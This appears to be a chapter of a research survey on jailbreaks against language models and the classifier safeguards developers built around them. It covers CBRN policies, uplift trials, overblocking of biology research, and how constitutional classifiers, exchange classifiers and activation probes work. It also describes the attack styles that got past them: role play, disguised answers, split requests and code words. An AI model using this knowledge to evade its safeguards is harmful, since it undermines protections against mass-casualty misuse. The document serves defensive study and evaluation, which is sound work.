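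Cunningham and colleagues found a similar loss in a much stronger model. They applied two attacks that had worked against an earlier classifier system to Claude Opus 4, a leading Anthropic model of 2025, and tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under the other. Since guessing would score 25 per cent, the first attack removed about 85 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half.

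These losses of ability reduce uplift, but they are a poor substitute for a patch. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can develop methods that preserve more of the model's ability, and the difference between their two attacks makes this plausible. A weakened model may also still be able to answer a simple request, even if it can no longer answer a difficult one.

### The same methods on newer models

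In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-tested 11 published methods on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, and the trend was particularly clear within each series.

An attack counted as successful only if the model understood the harmful request and answered it completely. To test the automated grader, people labelled 330 answers from GPT-4o-mini that contained no refusal phrase. The published scores imply that only about 73 of these answers, or 22 per cent, were real successes. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have overstated the number more than fourfold. Many of the failures came from methods that rewrite or split up a request, because the model ended up answering a different question from the original.

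Their main grader agreed with the human labels 97 per cent of the time, and the cheaper version they used for the re-test agreed 95 per cent of the time. Souly and colleagues' grader recognised only about 26 per cent of the real successes in this collection, so it may have been too strict and made the 37 methods look weaker than they were. But it had matched human ratings closely in Souly and colleagues' own study. Each grader did well on answers that its own team had arranged for people to label, so a comparison on labels from a third group would be more convincing.

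Huang and colleagues warn that a low attack success rate does not always mean better safeguards. Smaller models sometimes looked safer because they could not follow a complicated jailbreak and gave irrelevant answers. Larger models can follow the instructions, so they may be more vulnerable once an attack gets past their refusal training. Wei and colleagues' tests with encoded requests had shown the same pattern. However, limited capability cannot easily explain the fall in success rates over time, because the newer model is also more capable.

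A bigger limitation is that the attacks were not adapted to the newer models. When a method needed a model to help produce its prompts, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini or Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. Prompts tuned on those models may transfer badly to later ones, and developers have had time to train against published methods. The fall is therefore good evidence that old jailbreaks stop working, but weak evidence that new ones are harder to find. Nasr and colleagues did adapt their attacks to each target, and they got past all 12 of the published defences they tested. Their success rates were above 90 per cent for most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them.

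## 2023–2026: why weapons requests are defended first

Safeguards cost money and block harmless requests, so developers do not defend every subject equally. Since 2023 the leading companies have prioritized chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They wrote this priority into published policies that commit them to stronger safeguards once their models can give dangerous help.

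### From a threshold to a safeguard

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Under both, the company describes a dangerous ability in advance, called a capability threshold, and tests new models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must apply stronger protections. Anthropic's policy also requires them when the company has not yet shown that a model is far enough below the threshold.

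Until 2025, Anthropic relied on baseline protections, including training its models to refuse dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) requests. It first went further with Claude Opus 4, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The *System card* for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) describes the tests behind the decision, including expert probing, long virology tasks and trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. The tests did not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, but Anthropic could not rule it out and applied them as a precaution.

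These protections included classifiers on requests and answers, monitoring for jailbreaks that got past them, and a bug bounty. Anthropic also planned to retrain the classifiers on synthetic imitations of each jailbreak it discovered, much as Peng and colleagues had proposed. More than 100 security controls guard the model's parameters, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any classifiers.

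OpenAI reached a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. It rated the agent "High" in biology and chemistry, the first of its products to get that rating, according to Fortune (2025). A model counts as High if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so, and called the rating precautionary. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for not waiting for such evidence. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating on the same grounds, and later extended it to GPT-5.5 Instant, the first of its Instant models to receive it.

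These decisions made jailbreaks more important to the companies. A developer that is sure its model cannot help with a weapon can release the model even with weak safeguards. Once the developer is no longer sure, its case for release depends on the safeguards, and a jailbreak undermines that case.

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic defines both in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable is open to everyone and has stricter safeguards.

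| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Developer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm | No definitive evidence for ChatGPT agent, but treated as reached |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Hard to say with full confidence for Mythos 5.1, but treated as reached |
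| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon | Not reached by Mythos 5.1 |

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) gives the same verdicts for that model. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the tests, and several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 had not improved. Anthropic still gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biology safeguards already on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. As it had with Opus 4, the company applied stricter protections than its verdict required.

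Whether a model crosses CB-2 depends heavily on how Anthropic words the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each new system card on his blog, objects that a 2026 revision weakened CB-2 by making it harder to reach. A model used to cross it by significantly helping threat actors, but now has to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists. The system card called this change a clarification. Weeks later, in its *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but also that without safeguards it could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Under the older wording, that finding would have been hard to distinguish from crossing the threshold.

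The newest releases fit the pattern. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again judged that the model did not reach CB-2. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees but complains that nobody outside the company knows what test result would change that judgment. OpenAI has started to test for broader research skills. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes exploratory tests of whether a model can predict the results of unpublished experiments, devise new computational methods and complete a simulated laboratory workflow.

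A company can also leave gaps in a protection that its policy requires. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had left its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The company disclosed this itself and downgraded a verdict it had published in February. The public did not have access to these conversations, so the lapse is weak evidence about public jailbreaks, but it shows that a required safeguard may be missing where outside testers never look.

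### The case for putting weapons first

The main argument for defending against weapons requests first is that a biological attack could kill a great many people, and no later patch would undo it. For most other misuse, such as writing spam, a developer can accept some early failures, learn from them and retrain the model.

Blocking these requests should also inconvenience few people, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot how to produce and disperse a nerve agent. But novelists, students and journalists often ask about crime or drugs, so a strict filter on those subjects would block many legitimate questions.

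Weapons are also comparatively easy to describe, which matters because Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless requests. A developer can list dangerous agents and the steps needed to make them. Fraud is harder to describe because a message asking for a bank transfer may be honest, and only facts outside the conversation would show whether it is.

Finally, a weapons project needs reliable help at many steps, as Sharma and colleagues pointed out. A jailbreak must therefore be very reliable to get a novice through the whole project. Suppose the project needs 20 answers, and a jailbreak gets each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting all 20 at the first attempt is p²⁰, which is about one in a million if p is 0.5 and about 12 per cent if p is 0.9.

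The defender's real advantage is smaller than this, because an attacker can retry a failed question and some failures will not matter. But each retry gives the developer another chance to detect the attacker through monitoring. Developers can therefore tolerate narrow jailbreaks more easily than universal ones.

Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 measures target help with long CBRN workflows that goes beyond what people could already do without language models. They do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks, misuse unrelated to CBRN, or answers to single questions such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent. A public jailbreak that makes Claude write insults or explain how to pick a lock could therefore keep working for months even if the ASL-3 measures were working as intended. Someone who tests only weapons questions will see far more progress against jailbreaks than someone who tests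 everything the model is supposed to refuse.

### Biology is not like the rest of CBRN

CBRN covers four kinds of weapon, and an attacker faces different obstacles with each. A pathogen can reproduce and spread from person to person, so a small quantity could in principle cause a pandemic. A chemical weapon harms only the people its material reaches, so causing mass casualties requires making and dispersing a lot of it. For a nuclear weapon, the main obstacle is getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely and no chatbot can supply. A radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, is technically simpler, but the attacker still needs a strong radioactive source, and the damage is usually local.

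Anthropic's ASL-3 protections covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, as does OpenAI's High threshold in this area. The tests focus even more on biology. The automated tests in Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card cover virology, DNA synthesis and the design of biological sequences, while its evidence on chemistry comes from expert reviewers.

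These reviewers rated the model's uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The biology experts gave a median of 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. The chemistry experts disagreed sharply. Two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, a rating of 3, and another gave it a 0. With so few reviewers, the chemistry ratings mainly show how uncertain the assessment is.

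The case for giving biology priority is also complicated. Biology has the worst potential harm but a very large number of legitimate users, and vaccine research and weapons research can involve the same laboratory methods. A classifier can identify an attack plan fairly precisely, but separating dangerous requests from legitimate ones in ordinary virology is much harder.

### Do chatbots help novices in the laboratory?

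All of this assumes that a jailbroken model would really help a would-be attacker. The best direct test so far found no such benefit for beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. The researchers registered the design and statistical analysis in advance, and independent adjudicators judged the results. The main outcome was completing a series of laboratory tasks, which 5.2 per cent of novices with access to language models did, against 6.6 per cent of those without.

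This is good evidence against a very large effect, but it rests on about four successes in one group and five in the other, so different results for one or two people could have reversed the order. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points worse with a model to 7 points better, so the trial cannot rule out that the models doubled the success rate. The success rate also reveals little about whether one group got further before failing, because more than nine in ten people failed in both groups.

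The models date from mid-2025, and developers have since released several much more capable generations. The participants were novices, so the trial provides little evidence about trained biologists. Its tasks represented dual-use laboratory work in general, whereas an actual weapons project would add obstacles such as obtaining a dangerous pathogen and dispersing it. A model might help more or less with those than it did with the trial's tasks.

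The novices may have failed partly because the models gave them bad advice. SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often been incorrect, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Developers can correct bad advice by training better models, so the trial's result may not last. People often suggest that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that one learns by doing and cannot easily get from text. If the novices failed because they lacked that skill, better models might not help much.

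More recent models still make this kind of mistake. According to Anthropic, reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found scaling errors of an order of magnitude and doses that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. Even without a jailbreak, then, novices face some of the same trouble as they would from the jailbreak tax, the drop in answer quality that Nikolić and colleagues measured after jailbreaks.

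The evidence of uplift is stronger for people who already have training. In one exercise, teams of one PhD-level biologist and one language model expert had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on three. The specialist teams scored marginally higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

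Mowshowitz quotes similar results from two more exercises using Mythos 5.2, in which 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it; the equivalent estimate for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. However, no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. None of these exercises is described as having a control group without a model, so the estimates of what people could have done alone are opinions. The exercises also tested planning, and a good plan can still fail in the laboratory.

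The studies suggest that current models help trained people more than novices. This fits poorly with CB-1 and OpenAI's High rating, which both concern people with little expertise. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*). The five cases it described show that people with relevant skills do make worrying requests, though research that could support a weapon does not prove that anyone meant to build one.

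### The price that biologists pay

The most concrete criticism of this priority is that it obstructs legitimate research. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said that they triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. That average covers all users, so it does not show how often biologists were affected. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives, but still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If that cut was safe, most of the original blocks were unnecessary.

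Independent tests also found heavy overblocking. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, maintains 542 expert-written biology prompts. Some cover topics that it thinks developers should restrict for everyone, some cover work that should be open to verified researchers, and others cover biology that everyone should be able to ask about. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model answered only about 37 per cent of the benign prompts in October 2026, rising to 57 per cent in early November. Some of these prompts are deliberately close to the boundary, so the model probably answers a larger share of everyday biology questions. A researcher working near that boundary would still have found it hard to use.

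Developers reply that they can narrow the filters and make exceptions. Fable 5.2 blocks about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, but passes them to the less restricted Opus 5, which answers instead. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This is reasonable for an established laboratory, but less so for a student or independent researcher who cannot easily pass verification.

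Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that Opus 5 seemed marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology, and asks why Fable needs stricter biology filters than Opus. Anthropic attributed the difference to other weaknesses in Opus 5, such as checking its own work unproductively and over-engineering its solutions. Developers may be able to correct these habits fairly quickly, so the habits are a weak reason for a lasting difference in safeguards.

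Excessive caution could also increase risk. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* warns that treating ordinary biomedical questions as suspicious would encourage researchers to use less accountable channels. For example, an open-weight model run on a laboratory's own computers leaves no record with the developer. The article still supports monitoring if it has clear rules and keeps data for a limited time.

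Critics can also point to the weak evidence of uplift. If novices gain little, strict filters are certain to hinder researchers, while the harm they are meant to prevent is uncertain. Supporters of precaution reply that waiting for proof might mean waiting for an attack, and that safeguards take time to build and test. Anthropic gave the second reason for activating ASL-3 early. The reply is persuasive for a narrow filter aimed at weapons production but weaker for one that stops most biology research, because the broader filter blocks many more legitimate requests and may add little protection.

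Companies also have selfish reasons to put weapons first. A link to a mass-casualty attack would ruin a developer's reputation and expose it to lawsuits, while everyday harms such as harassment are spread over many victims and attract less attention. This could lead a company to spend too much on preventing the disaster it would be blamed for. The severity of such an attack is still a good reason to put weapons first. A company's self-interest gives more reason to doubt its reports about its own safeguards than to doubt this priority, and is therefore a reason to want outsiders to test those safeguards.

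### What the law asks for

Anthropic's system card lists two sets of rules that the company has to meet, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Gounder, a physician who writes about public health, therefore understates developers' duties in *Anthropic report* (2026) by saying that there are no legal guardrails against such misuse and that Anthropic acted voluntarily.

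The California law requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Its definition of that risk includes a model giving expert-level help to create or release a CBRN weapon, if this could contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The definition excludes information already publicly available in a similar form from other sources. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures make a similar exception.

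The European code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. CBRN is one of the risks that signatories of the code must always consider, and their safeguards should withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking.

Neither text sets a maximum attack success rate or a deadline for patching a jailbreak. Each requires the developer to assess the risk and document its decisions, but lets it choose its own thresholds and safeguards. A company could therefore comply while a public jailbreak still works, especially a narrow one. Gounder's complaint is stronger if it means that the law guarantees no particular level of protection.

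## 2025–January 2026: classifiers around the model

Anthropic found that training a model on successful attacks was not a dependable defence against universal jailbreaks. In early experiments by Sharma and colleagues, the training did not reliably carry over to new formats, for example from ordinary text to computer code. They therefore left the model as it was and built filters around it, a method they published in January 2025 as Constitutional Classifiers. A year later Anthropic described a successor that needs far less compute to run.

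### From written rules to a filter

The "constitution" lists in ordinary language what the filter should block and what it should allow. In the version for chemical weapons, forbidden topics include acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while allowed topics include common medicines and school chemistry. Training on examples from the allowed list improved robustness by over 40 per cent, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without blocking it.

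To turn the rules into training data, the researchers had a language model with no refusal training write requests on the topics in both lists, then answer them. Another model removed any accidental refusals. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and added harmless requests from contractors. They then trained two language models on this data, one to classify inputs and the other to classify outputs.

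The input classifier blocks harmful requests and attempts to set up a secret code with the model. The output classifier sees only the answer, so it might not be able to interpret one written in that code.

After each token of the answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as this estimate exceeds a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears, but the system cannot take back what it has already shown. In a test on 10,000 answers from jailbreak attempts, the classifiers blocked 96.7 per cent, but in 117 cases the user would already have seen harmful content by the time the answer stopped.

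Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from their red-teaming. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of the prompts, and refusal training reduced this only to 14 per cent. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2 per cent, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The starting rate was low because testers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the filters, so even an unguarded model did not give the answer they wanted.

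### A bounty for ten answers

The researchers tested a prototype through a bug bounty run by HackerOne. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited took part actively. Each participant received ten questions about CBRN weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that worked on all of them. An answer passed if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed.

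Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When an answer had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five. More than 30 reports contained an acceptable answer to the easiest question, but only four did for the hardest, so a test with easier questions could have made the same filters look much weaker.

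Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that the bounty counted only a single jailbreak that worked on every question. He thought a jailbreak that worked on some questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The nine reports support him, since all nine could count as universal jailbreaks under the 2026 paper's majority definition. However, Sharma and colleagues found that many of the best reports relied more on exploiting the grading than on getting past the filters, for example with very long answers that earned marks for general information.

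They also tried to estimate what partial success would be worth to an attacker. Suppose a project has 50 steps, and full instructions give a 95 per cent chance of completing each one, while half-detailed instructions give 50 per cent. Their best tester's record suggested full detail on 60 per cent of steps and half detail on the rest. The average chance per step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77,

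so the chance of completing all 50 steps falls from about 8 per cent (0.95⁵⁰) to about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰). Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative, and it ignores retries.

A larger problem is that the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No company could sell such a product, and a filter that blocks so much harmless text will block many attacks too. The bounty therefore showed that filters could make universal jailbreaks hard to find, but not whether they could do so without refusing so many harmless requests.

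### A usable version and the public challenge

Sharma and colleagues next built a cheaper system that covered only chemical weapons. They expanded the list of allowed topics, trained on more data and adjusted the thresholds. In a large set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

This version's 23.7 per cent computing overhead and 0.38 per cent refusal rate limited its practical use. The refusal figure is the increase over the unguarded model, about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and was not statistically significant. The classifiers blocked 1.5 per cent of questions from a standard chemistry test but 26 per cent of those from a much harder one, so a working chemist would have met far more refusals than the average user. A version of the same system with rules for all CBRN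 weapons refused about 1.74 per cent of production traffic.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Sharma and colleagues put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online and invited the public to jailbreak it. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. The 339 people who passed the first level held more than 300,000 chats and spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge.

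Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one, which needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two got answers to every question but had no single method that met the contest's rules. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The most successful methods disguised the dangerous content or used role play, often in the system instructions. Role play, the mechanism behind DAN, still had some use more than two years after DAN appeared, at least when combined with other methods. Copied prompts did poorly. None of the successful reports in the earlier bounty used well-known universal jailbreaks, although these still worked on models without classifiers.

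The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have retrained them on each new attack, as in the Rapid Response study. Even so, public testers found a universal jailbreak within a week, which invited testers had not done in two months.

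### Reading the answer beside the request

Further testing of the 2025 design revealed two kinds of attack that got past it, one that split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces and one that disguised the answer. Both relied on each classifier checking only part of the conversation. An answer in code words can look harmless if the filter checks it without the request that set up the code.

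Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier". It checks the request alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes them, each time together with the request. Their existing input classifier already worked well in this role, so they did not need a new training method.

The researchers compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got more than five of eight questions answered. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the researchers' own rebuilt version of the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, or about half as many per query. Four of the 13 attacks on the old system worked on all eight questions, as did one of the two on the exchange classifier.

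However, the exchange classifier raised the compute needed for the safeguards by half, because it was a larger model than the output classifier it replaced.

### Escalating instead of refusing

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade. A classifier that uses less compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the full classifier, which decides whether to block them.

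A false alarm in the cheap classifier costs a little computing but does not produce a refusal. The developer can therefore set it to be very suspicious, which lets a weak model do the job. In this system it flagged about 10 per cent of traffic, and it cost about a third as much to run as the full classifier. If the full classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of screening is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units,

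and about 77 per cent of that goes on the cheap classifier, which has to read everything. Together with newer models and faster software, the cascade made the safeguards 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier alone.

The saving did not noticeably weaken the defence. Testers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier, and none of the five worked on all eight questions. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

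### Probes on the model's activations

The cheap classifier was now the main expense, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe on the main model's activations. Let a(t) be the list of activations after token t, taken from every layer of the model. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b to get a score:

z(t) = W · a(t) + b.

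It then converts the score into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(t))).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and higher scores give higher probabilities. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs only about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The trouble with judging each token separately is that a single odd one can produce a very high score. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

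average(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16.

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8. The token scoring 8 would, on its own, give a probability of harm above 99.9 per cent, but the average is (8 − 60) / 16 = −3.25, which gives about 4 per cent. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is 2 and the probability is 88 per cent. The smoothed probe responds more to sustained evidence than to isolated spikes. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and too much smoothing made the probe worse. The deployed system replaces the fixed window with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

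Training a probe is also difficult because the label "harmful" applies to a whole exchange, although much of its text may be innocent. If two answers share a harmless opening and only one becomes dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50 per cent throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each position by e^average(t), so a position with an average of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −3. The probe then incurs little penalty for rating the opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm in a harmless answer.

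The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. About 1.4 per cent of the attacks got past it, only slightly more than got past the full classifier. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The attacks were also static, and nobody had written them to defeat a probe, so the test is weak evidence of how the probe would perform against an attacker who adapts.

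The final system uses the probe to screen all traffic. When the score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05 per cent. Refusing every exchange the probe escalated would have produced about 110 times as many refusals.

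### How much better the new systems are

The single high-risk vulnerability that testers found in the final system, in some 1,700 hours of red-teaming, took 30 hours of work.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Cost (old system = 100) | Production traffic refused (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073 |
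| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the evidence of greater robustness is weaker because so few vulnerabilities were found. If the final system were no better than the old one, it would still do at least this well by chance about 15 per cent of the time. Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. That is better evidence, but a gap this large would still arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time.

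The test conditions also changed. The systems guarded different Claude models, and for the last two systems the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with the marking scheme. The higher reward and the samples should have helped the testers, so the newer systems may be somewhat stronger than the table suggests. But it may also have been harder to get the models to answer the new questions.

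Anthropic's comparison of refusal rates is more misleading. The company reports an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The higher figure comes from the small sample of conversations in the 2025 paper, where the filter covered only chemical weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their rebuilt version of the old system, it refused 0.073 per cent of production traffic, so the improvement is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate designs.

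Readers may also be confused because versions of the paper name different production systems. The abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, names the two-stage cascade, with a refusal rate of 0.036 per cent, while the later version names the system with the probe.

### What a threshold costs

Small differences in these percentages matter because popular chat services handle so many exchanges. Per million exchanges, a refusal rate of 0.38 per cent means 3,800 refusals, 0.05 per cent means 500, and the prototype's 44 per cent would have meant 440,000.

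Probably only a few of these refusals are correct, since hardly anyone asks for help with chemical weapons. If 10 exchanges in every million were truly dangerous and the filter caught them all, one refusal in 380 would be justified at 3,800 refusals per million, and one in 50 at 500 per million. The more precise filter annoys fewer people and leaves the developer with far fewer harmless cases to sort through when looking for real attackers.

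With a given classifier, the developer can reduce refusals by raising the threshold, but more attacks will then get through. Or it can choose a wide safety margin, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, and accept that the filter will catch more harmless requests. Only a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on difficult chemistry questions at the same level of robustness, so some false positives come from a classifier's limited knowledge of the subject.

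Cheaper and more precise filters can also cover more subjects. If a company ran five filters like the 2025 one, each for a different danger, and no two refused the same exchange, they would refuse 19,000 exchanges per million and more than double its computing costs. If each filter instead refused 0.05 per cent of exchanges and added about 1 per cent to computing costs, which is Anthropic's estimate for the final system on Claude Opus 4, the five would refuse 2,500 per million and add about 5 per cent to costs. The real figures would depend on the subject, because some kinds of harmful request are harder to tell apart from ordinary ones.

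A developer can update these filters without retraining the main model, so the patch cannot make that model worse at mathematics or programming. If a new kind of attack appears, the developer can add a rule or new examples, generate training data and retrain a much smaller classifier. Probes are a partial exception because each one depends on the activations of a particular model. A new model needs a new probe, although the developer can reuse the training data.

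Separate filters also add software that can fail. During the 2024 bounty, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report look like a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues found similar faults during their own development and concluded that developers should test the complete service as well as the classifier.

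### Similar systems at Google and OpenAI

Of the developers discussed here other than Anthropic, Google has published the most detailed account of a comparable system. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers tested the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. The study covers only users' requests and leaves the model's answers to future work.

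Google's cascade lets a request through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. A language model decides the cases in between. Consulting that model on 8 per cent of requests gave fewer errors than using the probe or the model alone, although the error bars were wide. Another version of the cascade beat the language model at about a fiftieth of its cost. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, cannot block an exchange until the separate classifier has also read it.

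The main technical problem was long text. If a 10,000-token document contains 20 harmful tokens that score 6 and the rest score −2, the average score is about −1.98, so a probe that averages over the whole document would miss the harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues got better results by using either the highest score of any single token or the highest average of any ten consecutive tokens. Averaging over a short run still smooths out isolated spikes, much as Anthropic's 16-token window does. They could also have trained the probes on long documents, but that would have cost over ten times as much.

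The results from Kramár and colleagues also cast some doubt on Anthropic's claim that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations, which probes read, than its final answer. They report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. The two teams studied different subjects, and Anthropic's final system includes a separate classifier that also reads the answer, so both could be right about their own systems. Cyberattacks are a particularly hard case because requests from attackers closely resemble those from people defending their own networks.

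OpenAI has used a two-stage filter for biology since 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology, and a second one that uses more compute then examines those that are. A filter for a topic is easier to build than one for jailbreak attempts, but it also sends harmless biology conversations, such as homework help, to the second stage.

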